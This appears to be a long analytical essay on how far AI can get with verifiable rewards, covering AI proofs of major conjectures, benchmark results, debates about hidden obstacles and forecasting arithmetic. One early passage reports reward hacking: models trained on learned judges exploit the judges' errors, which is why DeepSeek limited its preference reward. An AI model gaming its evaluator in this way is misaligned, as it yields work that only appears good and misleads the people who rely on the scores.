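Surprisingly, the bottom row of the table shows that practice at chat, with no right answers, improved mathematics almost as much as practice at mathematics did. Chat is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities that the model already had from reading. If so, the same effect explains some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to chat, and the effect may be smaller in models that companies have already trained to answer well.

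The chat scores also depend on an AI judge, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues switched to a judge from another company, the scores fell to 21.9 for the chat copy and 8.9 for the mathematics copy, but the order stayed the same.

Patel suggests a reason why verifiable rewards produce uneven skills. A model can pass a test by thinking a problem through or by recognising its type and applying a familiar trick, and both earn the same reward. The trick turns up more often in early attempts, so training reinforces it, and the more general approach becomes rarer. Patel thinks this is how models can be world-class at programming contests and still leave obvious bugs throughout a large program.

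Companies use substitutes where they have no verifier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that learned logic and code from fixed rules, and report writing from another language model that marked its drafts against a list of criteria. The judge could mark each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied, but experts often disagreed with its middle grade, so the developers cut the grades to two. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to train a reward that recognises expert writing, because models trained without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

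Learned judges make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores will learn to exploit those mistakes, so DeepSeek avoided them for mathematics. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used the preference reward for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit the judge. Go programs can train on millions of games without this problem because the rules determine who wins. An imperfect judge stops being useful much sooner, which limits how much this kind of training can improve a model at work that only people can assess.

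### Mathematics as the hard test

A proof checker such as Lean is as exact as the rules of Go. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. But a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate result. Mathematics also has no opponent to keep the difficulty at a suitable level. It therefore shows how far AI can get with a perfect verifier but without most of Go's other advantages.

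*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used a method close to the one for Go. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each by trying possible steps, and trained on the results Lean accepted, which prepared it for harder problems. During the Olympiad, it also made up variations on each contest problem and trained on those, so it could learn from easier versions of the problem instead of from an evenly matched opponent.

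Tree search works better in Lean than in English because Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after each step. AlphaProof solved three of the six contest problems and a second program solved a fourth, for a combined score at the silver medal level. But people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

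Two years later, AI was proving famous conjectures. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

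On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. As Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two very similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. A computer can find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

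The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had written in that language. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Claude is a general language model that also writes code and answers letters, whereas AlphaProof could do only formal mathematics.

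In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. Because a person helped choose the direction, the proof is weaker evidence about AI's research taste than about its ability to solve problems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also unusually good evidence because nobody picked the problem after the fact; people had named it as a warning sign for decades. With earlier AI proofs, a sceptic could suspect that companies had tried many famous problems and announced the ones that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz also reports that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

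Yudkowsky, quoted in the same article, thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible because Yudkowsky's claim is only about work that one can test. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training with a verifier improved chat, but much less than practice at chat did.

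### Who chooses the problem

In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said AI lacked the creativity to come up with a meaningful conjecture, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis as one example. He thought posing such a conjecture was much harder than solving a difficult problem. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Riemann posed it. People also posed the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP.

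A proof checker doesn't help mathematicians choose what to prove. Lean would accept a correct proof that there is a prime between 20 and 30, just as it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing good questions lacks almost every property that Wei says makes a task easy to train on, because mathematicians disagree about which questions are good and may need decades to find out.

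Still, solving a problem is partly a matter of posing new ones. A long proof depends on finding intermediate statements worth proving, and nobody supplies those in advance. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression of the full proof was that it used something completely different. Together with Moshkovitz's remark, this suggests that AI can already invent a good deal while pursuing a goal that people have set, though these proofs don't show whether it can choose worthwhile goals itself.

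Some mathematicians object to the choice of goal. On September 11, 2026, before any of these three proofs, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

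The Riemann proof soon illustrated their point. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was excited by the proof but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it enormously. Until they do, verification has shown that the hypothesis is true but has done little for the goal the medallists care about.

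This objection is weaker as an argument about timelines. A company that wants a more capable model can use a training method even if nobody understands why it works, and AI researchers often do this. The medallists' warning does apply to the parts of AI research that aim at understanding, such as working out whether a model is safe.

### Unfamiliar games

The trained Go network could play only Go. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether newer systems can learn games they have never seen. Its small video games come without instructions, so a player has to work out from experience what the controls do and what counts as winning. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis likewise lists learning a new game among the things language models can't do.

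In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Unlike AlphaZero, these models have to work out the rules of each new game as they play, so what they learned before must be helping them. Go networks lacked this kind of transfer. The speed of the change also shows that a low score may not be a lasting limit.

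The scores don't necessarily show a general ability to handle anything new. Companies had eight months to build practice games in a similar style, so the type of game may have become familiar even if each game was new. The two setups scored about 30 points apart, so some of the success depended on the software around the model, which people adapted. And although the player has to discover how to win, the designers decided beforehand what counts as winning. In open-ended research, nobody has yet decided what counts as success, and a researcher may have to change the goal halfway through.

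## The argument from obstacles that no benchmark shows

A sceptic can accept that AI now learns unfamiliar games and still expect a long wait for automated research, because the next obstacle may be one that no existing benchmark tests. Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent much of their 2025 debate on this argument.

An audience member named Mateusz stated this argument most clearly, borrowing from debates about AI safety. In those debates, a pessimist describes a way that AI could go wrong, an optimist suggests a remedy, and the pessimist describes another problem. After enough rounds, the optimist should expect a further problem that nobody has thought of. Mateusz thought Demski was in the optimist's position about language models. Benson-Tilsen could name a shortcoming and Demski could suggest a plausible fix, but they had no reason to think their list of shortcomings was complete. Mateusz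 concluded that anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs an understanding of intelligence that covers every shortcoming in advance.

Their dispute about data is typical. Benson-Tilsen said that language models need far more text than a person does. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a human learner gets, whose entries had matched GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski thought the contest's small budgets explained the gap, and that a bigger effort might reach GPT-4's level. Even if he was right about data, other shortcomings would remain.

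### The claim that important ideas are missing

Demski wasn't sure that this was Benson-Tilsen's own argument, and Benson-Tilsen's main claim doesn't depend on a long list of shortcomings. He thinks a very capable mind probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which are ideas about how to learn and think that can be built into a program. He thinks people have few such ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that they already have most of the ones they need. He compares computer chips to piles of steel, which don't turn into bridges by chance.

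He most often says that AI lacks the ability to form its own concepts. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and then learns the word, whereas a language model takes the concept mostly from what people have written.

Benson-Tilsen defends this claim against the objection that language models can do so many things. When a model did something that had seemed to require general intelligence, people concluded that the model had more general intelligence than they had expected. Benson-Tilsen argues that they should also have concluded that the task required less of it than they had thought, as they eventually did with chess.

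Demski objected that the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off, even while engineers are building them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that having engineers at work makes a bridge much more likely. But he said you can't predict that the first bridge ever will be finished within a few years unless you know what building it involves or have seen its core parts work.

He is right that we can't get a date from effort alone, but we can't get one from his argument either. He says that because we don't know enough about the missing ideas, we should spread a forecast over a wide range of years. That range includes the next few years, and how much probability to give them depends on how many ideas are missing, which he says nobody knows.

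### Why a high score can hide obstacles

Benson-Tilsen points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always short and similar to one another, with a clear definition of success. It is hard to build a benchmark any other way. But such tasks can't reveal obstacles that appear only months into a project or only when nobody has defined success. A system that fails early also never reaches the later obstacles. In Newman's example, a self-driving car had to keep to its lane before it could encounter a fire crew.

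Companies also train their models for the benchmarks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers for the exact abilities that benchmarks measure. A better score may mean that the company has paid to remove one obstacle without making the model better at dealing with unfamiliar ones. Millidge moved his timeline slightly later for this reason.

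The spending could also be a reason for optimism, since companies can repeat whatever works, but experts can write examples only for obstacles that somebody has noticed.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much they have yet to see. The mathematician I. J. Good published one method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Suppose a team records 20 failures of an AI system and sorts them by cause, and 8 of them have a cause that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate is

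P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N = 8 / 20 = 40%

where N is the number of failures and n₁ is the number whose kind appears exactly once. To see why this works, remove one failure at a time and check whether the other 19 include another of its kind. For 8 of the 20 they don't, so each of those would have come as a surprise.

The estimate is of the share of future failures that will be of a new kind, not the number of new kinds. The 40% could come from two common causes or a hundred rare ones. The estimate also doesn't measure how long each cause will take to fix, and it changes if the team sorts the failures into broader groups.

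The method's biggest limitation is its assumption that future tasks will resemble past ones. If the 20 failures came from day-long programming tasks, the team should expect about 40% of the next failures on such tasks to be new, but it can't apply that figure to a six-month research project. Similarly, a company with 1,000 recorded failures, only 10 of them one of a kind, couldn't conclude that just 1% of failures in research will be new. The two sides disagree about whether the tasks that AI already does are enough like open-ended research, so neither can settle the argument with this estimate.

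### Multiplying the odds

Suppose ten obstacles stand between current AI and automated research, and each has a 90% chance of being overcome by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are overcome by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forecaster can therefore be confident about each obstacle and still expect automation to arrive later. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance for each obstacle would have to be about 93%.

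The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption about the ten obstacles | Chance that all fall in time |
|---|---|
| Independent, 90% each | 35% |
| Independent, 95% each | 60% |
| 90% each, but one advance would remove six of them | 59% |
| 90% each on average, but all depend on how well AI research goes | 65% |
| 90% each, and they all fall or all remain | 90% |

In the third row, only five separate things have to go right, so the chance is 0.9⁵. The fourth row assumes an 80% chance that AI research goes well and a 20% chance that it goes badly. Each obstacle has a 98% chance of being overcome if research goes well and a 58% chance if it goes badly, which is still 90% overall. But the failures now mostly occur together, so there are more cases in which nothing fails.

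Obstacles in AI are probably related. Training on answers that a computer can check improved AI systems at both mathematics and programming, and a shortage of money or chips would slow work on nearly everything.

The first two rows show how a small error grows. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a person can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and slightly underestimating the probability of each one. Readers accept the individual numbers because moderate probabilities sound reasonable. The essay's title refers to the opposite trick, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. Demski's suggestions for fixing language models, which included larger models, better training and BabyLM's techniques, could mislead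 in this way because they may all fail together if the whole approach is wrong.

### A forecast built from ten steps

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. They estimate the chance of each step toward it, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

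| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
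| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Readers objected that the steps are related, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps are strongly related but said they had allowed for this by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, would otherwise have been much lower. Multiplying is correct when forecasters do this properly, but the later steps make it hard. Forecasters have to imagine a world that already has cheap, fast-learning AGI and judge what people could build with its help.

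A commenter on the paper made a better objection, that the forecast treats too many things as necessary. The commenter compared it to adding up five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The chance is one half, but requiring all five to be above average gives 1 in 32. In the same way, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The commenter later conceded that the paper does consider algorithms much better than the brain's, and the authors replied that conditional probabilities solve the problem.

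Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for how the steps in their forecast depend on each other, but they include steps that automating AI research doesn't require. An AI that does AI research doesn't need robots, and it could cost more than $25 an hour to run, since a company would pay far more than that for an excellent researcher. Automating AI research may not require a massive increase in the world's chip production either. Removing those three steps and leaving the other probabilities unchanged raises the product from 0.4% to 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting something much harder than automated AI research, so their figure is a poor guide to it.

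Their reason for the 40% is more relevant here. One of them wrote that self-driving cars, unlike AlphaZero, had no cheap and accurate way to simulate or score performance, so companies had to send fleets onto real roads and pay people to label what happened. He could hardly imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming teacher by trial and error on children. But he added that AI might first get very good at AI research through massive practice, then use what it had learned to teach swimming without any child drowning. This would avoid most of the obstacles he had listed.

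### Retries and shortcuts

Demski's first reply to Mateusz was that researchers can retry, whereas in AI safety the first problem that everyone misses might be fatal. If a new training method doesn't work, a company loses some money and a few months.

How much retrying helps depends on each attempt's chance of success. If every attempt has a 20% chance of removing an obstacle, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance. If every attempt has a 0.1% chance, ten have only about a 1% chance, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas are more like this second case. Retrying also requires a way to recognise success. Demski says that AI researchers can try things and see whether they work. That is true of anything a benchmark measures, but a team that can't tell whether its new model has better research taste won't know whether to try again.

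His second reply is that only the obstacles holding back AI research have to be overcome. If those are three of the ten, the chance in the simple calculation rises from 35% to 73%. Demski doesn't think these AI systems would need much creativity. He thinks AI research has long had too few people to carry out ideas. A professor's plan for a thinking machine might take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could build such a machine in a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea in the literature and combine the ones that work.

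Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but doubted that it would more than double the pace. He also thought AI companies were mostly working on something else, so tripling their speed wouldn't help. Demski asked why progress towards superintelligence should be so unlike recent AI progress. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding several modest improvements that don't take a genius.

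Neither could prove his view of the missing ideas, but their disagreement shows that the number of obstacles matters less than whether any of them needs a rare insight. The time each obstacle takes makes this clearer.

### Why order matters

If researchers can retry, an obstacle usually delays them rather than stopping them for good, so forecasters should add up delays as well as multiply probabilities. If each of the ten obstacles takes six months on average to remove, and researchers can start on each one only after removing the one before, the total delay averages five years.

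If they can work on all ten at once, they have to wait only for the slowest. Assume that the durations are exponential, which means that an obstacle is equally likely to fall in any month, however long people have worked on it. With ten teams at work, the first success comes after 6/10 of a month on average. The next takes another 6/9 of a month, and so on until the last obstacle, which takes six months more. The total is

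6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 17.6 months

or about a year and a half. Doubling the number of obstacles to twenty would raise the average to ten years in sequence but to only 21.6 months in parallel. A long list of hidden obstacles is therefore a strong reason to expect delay only if researchers have to deal with them one after another.

Hidden obstacles often do come in sequence, because nobody can start work on a problem before noticing it. If five of the ten are visible now and the other five appear only when those are gone, clearing all ten takes about 27 months on average. Demski's second reply gives a reason to expect a shorter time. If the obstacles come strictly in sequence, but removing each one makes AI a better assistant and speeds up later work by 20%, the total falls from five years to two and a half.

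One very hard obstacle would outweigh all of this. If nine obstacles take about six months each and the tenth takes ten years, automation is at least ten years away, whether or not the teams work in parallel. That would fit Benson-Tilsen's view without requiring a long list of obstacles.

By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his forecast for superintelligence by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%, after considering what would have to happen first. The two big additions to how companies train language models, human ratings and checkable problems, had arrived roughly two years apart. At that rate, people would produce only one or two more before AI assistants became a large help with research. Superintelligence would arrive by 2030 only if those one or two were enough, or if larger training runs were enough on their own before the money for them ran out around 2028. He had said that with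 larger runs alone, the chance would be no more than 10%.

### The reply from evolution

People who expect AGI soon often point out that evolution produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding. It still overcame every obstacle, including those nobody has named. Human engineers can look ahead, copy good designs and test changes in hours. On this view, the remaining obstacles can't be both numerous and extremely hard, because evolution would never have got past them if they were.

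Benson-Tilsen agrees that people will be far faster than evolution and suggests a factor of about a million, but he doesn't think evolution's success makes the problem easy. Evolution produced variations along many dimensions at once, over an enormous number of generations. Selection also acted on whole lifetimes. It could favor a small genetic change that alters how a brain learns and pays off only after twenty years of experience, as readily as one that pays off in half a second.

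AI training gets most of its feedback from short tasks. Companies use small experiments to decide what goes into their few large training runs, so they mainly notice problems that show up in those experiments. Benson-Tilsen expects this to produce lopsided systems, very strong where feedback is quick and weak where it is slow. Demski agreed with this description, but not with the long timeline.

The comparison with evolution sets only a very loose limit on how long AGI could take. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly 600 million years, so even a process a million times faster would need 600 years, though Benson-Tilsen surely meant that factor only as a rough figure. The comparison is also subject to a selection effect, because anyone who makes it must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if intelligence almost never evolves. Evolution shows that a brain-sized object can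 be generally intelligent, so every obstacle can be overcome, but it is little help in forecasting the date.

Engineers can train models on a huge record of human thought, which evolution lacked. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this record contains what matters most. Mathematicians publish tidy proofs and leave out the false starts, half-formed ideas and small habits of mind that led to them. Demski thinks models can learn enough of those habits from existing text and from practice on hard problems. Demski said this point could change their minds, and later results can test it.

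### How the named obstacles have fared

In early 2025, Demski asked for examples of a language model contributing an insight to science or mathematics that wasn't already available elsewhere. Cole Wyeth, a sceptic, had predicted there would be none, because models could apply standard methods to new problems but couldn't do novel research. That June, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether the models were intelligent or only drawing on existing knowledge.

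Models were particularly weak at proofs. In the debate, Demski said that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible argument with a basic error in the middle, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer versions made the same errors, but they were harder to spot.

AI overcame this obstacle quickly. No AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but several systems got perfect scores in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then AI had also settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof checkers had confirmed the answers. That August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) said that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. It listed Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis among results that showed AI's limits as well as its abilities, but the successful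 proof followed in November.

Successes alone don't show how often AI fails. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Tao warned that the known successes came alongside many unreported failures. That was a good reason to doubt that AI was reliable at research mathematics, but it isn't a reason to think AI can't produce novel proofs.

Outside mathematics, the clearest rise in discovery is in computer security. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people reported software vulnerabilities much faster in 2026 than in 2025. For two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the additional reports credited AI. The rise was smaller for severe flaws, and the number of flaws that attackers exploited grew much more slowly. So AI is making real discoveries, but the total number of reports overstates how much they matter.

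Benson-Tilsen had named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: do insightful science independently, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, and match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data. He later thought the 300 should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

The proofs count against the first prediction, at least for mathematics. How strongly they do depends on what "on their own" means, since Alpöge helped to steer the most famous proof. The second prediction has held up better. *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown, who helped to build the poker program Libratus and now works at OpenAI, as saying after one of the company's announcements that its model "isn’t building new branches of mathematics". The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture did contain a new construction, so AI has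 some ability to invent concepts. Demski had worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen's wording makes that somewhat harder, because he asked for many concepts and left mathematicians to judge them.

The third prediction still stands, because the models behind these results learned from enormous amounts of text. A model can learn an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3 from little experience with that game, but only after that training. The results give some support to Demski's second reply, because at least in mathematics, AI didn't have to learn to manage on little data before it proved famous conjectures.

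The argument from favourable structure correctly predicts that AI would produce novel proofs before new concepts, because there is a verifier for proofs but not for concepts. An obstacle is also easier to describe precisely if there is a test for it, and a precise description gives companies something to train on. A list of named obstacles will therefore tend to contain the ones that AI overcomes soonest.

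The same bias affects estimates of how long obstacles last. AI overcame the difficulty with proofs that Demski described in about a year, but an average over only the obstacles AI has already overcome would leave out those that take longer. Still, a forecaster who thought in 2025 that novel proofs were decades away should now expect AI to overcome other obstacles sooner too.

Sceptics can also lean too heavily on benchmarks. One commenter on the 2025 debate thought models' poor performance at running a vending-machine business and playing Pokémon was the best evidence against short timelines. Demski replied that their performance was impressive given that nobody had trained them for such tasks. Another reader pointed out that models struggled with Pokémon partly because they were bad at interpreting images, a skill they don't need for AI research. The first commenter then named a better test,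 saying he would change his mind if models could complete realistic software tasks of more than 8 to 16 hours. By 2026, Greenblatt was reporting that AI could often complete massive software tasks if the results were easy to check.

Benchmarks can't show that every obstacle is gone, even when scores are high. They also can't show that an obstacle revealed by a low score will last, or that AI research depends on overcoming it. Predicting a long timeline requires a reason to think that at least one obstacle to AI research will take many years to remove. A single failed benchmark isn't such a reason, but Benson-Tilsen's claim about missing ideas would be if it is true.

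## Which parts of AI research can be scored like a game

The argument from favourable structure suggests that any lasting obstacle will be in work without the clear objective, reliable verifier and trials that take few resources that Go had. But AI research consists of several different jobs, and some have all three features.

### The steps of a project

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into coming up with and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. The first stage combines two very different jobs, choosing a question and proposing an answer to it. Researchers also have to decide whether each result matters and what to do next.

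*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a small project in which a researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text in each language. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so a researcher who gives every language an equal share has to use the Zulu text between four and five times.

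| Step | Clear objective? | Fast verifier? | Cheap trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No | No | No |
| Proposing an idea | If the question comes with a score | Only by running an experiment | If a small model will do |
| Writing code | Mostly | Yes, though some bugs pass the tests | Yes |
| Running experiments | Yes | Mostly | Small ones only |
| Reading results | Mostly | Repeating the run | Small ones only |
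| Deciding what to do next | Partly | Only after the next experiments | Small ones only |
| Judging importance | No | No, it can take years | No |

Code is the easiest step to score, but a program can pass its tests and still train a worse model than it should. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel recalls the researcher Ilya Sutskever saying that strong beliefs about which ideas should work help him decide, when an experiment fails, whether to look for a bug or give up the idea.

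Running an experiment on one chip is simple, but large training runs are harder because people have to recognise warning signs and step in during the run. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this. Interpreting a result can also require more training. If the error in the nine-language project falls slightly, the researcher has to train again from a different random start to find out whether the drop was luck.

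Choosing the next experiment is hard to score because the researcher sees only the result of the experiment they ran, not what the rejected ones would have shown. In Go, a program simulates alternative moves before it plays one.

AI research therefore has favourable structure when it comes to writing code and running most small experiments, but not when it comes to choosing questions or judging importance. Existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out, so rising scores are mostly evidence about the steps that were easiest to score.

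### Turning open problems into closed ones

The table may make the boundary look more permanent than it is. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that there is no real boundary between open problems and closed ones. He listed six marks of a well structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between.
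3. It can represent every move it might consider, legal or not.
4. It can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If it acts on the outside world, it can predict the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computing and searching.

Even chess fails this test. The best move is well defined in principle, but in practice a program has to maximise an approximate score, and each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured when a program is considering one move, but ill structured over a whole game.

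Simon thought people solve open problems in the same way. An architect starts with little more than a family's needs and a budget, and nobody could list in advance every material the architect might consider (Simon's list includes ice and camel hide). But while designing the house, the architect thinks of smaller problems with clear tests, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. Simon found the same pattern in an official's account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed and armour they wanted, each department then worked on its own part, and some fourteen departments settled the final details.

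On this view, most problems are open until somebody prepares them for a solver. Solving a prepared problem can still take real thinking. Simon and Allen Newell had argued that if all the thinking happened during the preparation, only the first problem of each kind would be difficult. The proof checker Lean is evidence for their argument, because it gives an exact test for a proof and the Riemann hypothesis is still very hard to prove.

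Simon's argument has weaknesses when applied to AI research. Separate solutions may not fit together, a danger he acknowledged in house design. Patel has heard rumours of training runs at AI companies that failed because individually good ideas worked badly together. Jang adds that the benefits of different improvements often overlap, and that some fade as chips get faster. He suspects this has happened to some of the techniques that reduced the compute needed to train KataGo. A team can therefore misjudge a whole project even if it scores each part correctly.

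Simon was also too confident about the methods of his time. He saw no reason to think AI needed new concepts to solve the most open-ended problems, and expected programs like his to solve them if given a large memory. The systems that now write research code came from neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. In 1973, Benson-Tilsen would have been right to say that important ideas were missing.

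### Ideas that no current test can value

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) draw a new boundary between searching for a solution within a given set of concepts and inventing a concept that changes what one can search for. Their examples of such concepts include negative numbers, entropy and the gene. They argue that AI is strong at searching but has two gaps in its ability to invent.

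The first is the vocabulary gap, the difficulty of creating a lasting new concept rather than recombining old ones. Cao and Yang define a useful concept, π, by how much it shortens the solutions to a family of problems:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to problem f that a solver can find with a given amount of searching. L′(f) is the length of the shortest solution it can find with the same amount of searching once it has the concept, and L(π) is the length of the concept's definition. The concept must also let the solver solve some problems it could not solve before.

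Suppose defining the concept takes 50 symbols and using it shortens each solution from 40 symbols to 30. Over ten problems, the total, including the definition, falls from 400 symbols to 350, so the concept is worth having. Over four problems, the total rises from 160 to 170, so the concept looks like a waste.

The same numbers illustrate the verifier gap, the difficulty of telling which new concepts to keep. If people know only four of the ten problems today, they will reject the concept even if they calculate correctly. The other six may be impossible to state until somebody adopts the concept. Cao and Yang distinguish this from the delay in testing a drug, where researchers know what success would look like and only have to wait for it.

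Patel's example from AI research is scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a language model's error will fall as it gets more computing power, data and parameters. Companies later used them to decide how to spend enormous sums. But Patel can't imagine an automatic procedure that, in 2015, would have picked out the scaling-laws paper as more important than any other paper with a plot in it.

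This is a good objection to the idea that companies can train AI in research judgement the way they train it in mathematics, using answers a computer can check. It is a weaker argument that people will remain necessary, because people had no such procedure in 2015 either. Cao and Yang say that science copes by letting many researchers follow their curiosity and finding out later which concepts were useful. Many copies of an AI system could do the same if somebody paid for the computing power.

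Scaling laws also support Simon's view. Nobody could have scored this important discovery beforehand, but it made much of the later research easier to score. Researchers could use the formulas to test an idea on several small models and estimate whether it would help a large one.

Cao and Yang wrote in July 2026, before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that was new to experts. That result suggests the vocabulary gap is narrower than they thought. It provides little evidence about the verifier gap, because the goal was fixed and Lean could check the proof.

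### What AlphaEvolve can do with a score

AlphaEvolve shows how far AI can get when somebody does supply a score. It is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its method. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

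1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, scores it, and adds it to the database if it is promising.

The language model can make many bad suggestions, because the scoring function filters them out. AlphaEvolve can save time by running each program on easy tests first and on slower ones only if the program does well.

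AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. The ordinary way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, which Google DeepMind (2025) says took 15 successive changes to the code. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for other sizes of table, 14 in all. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

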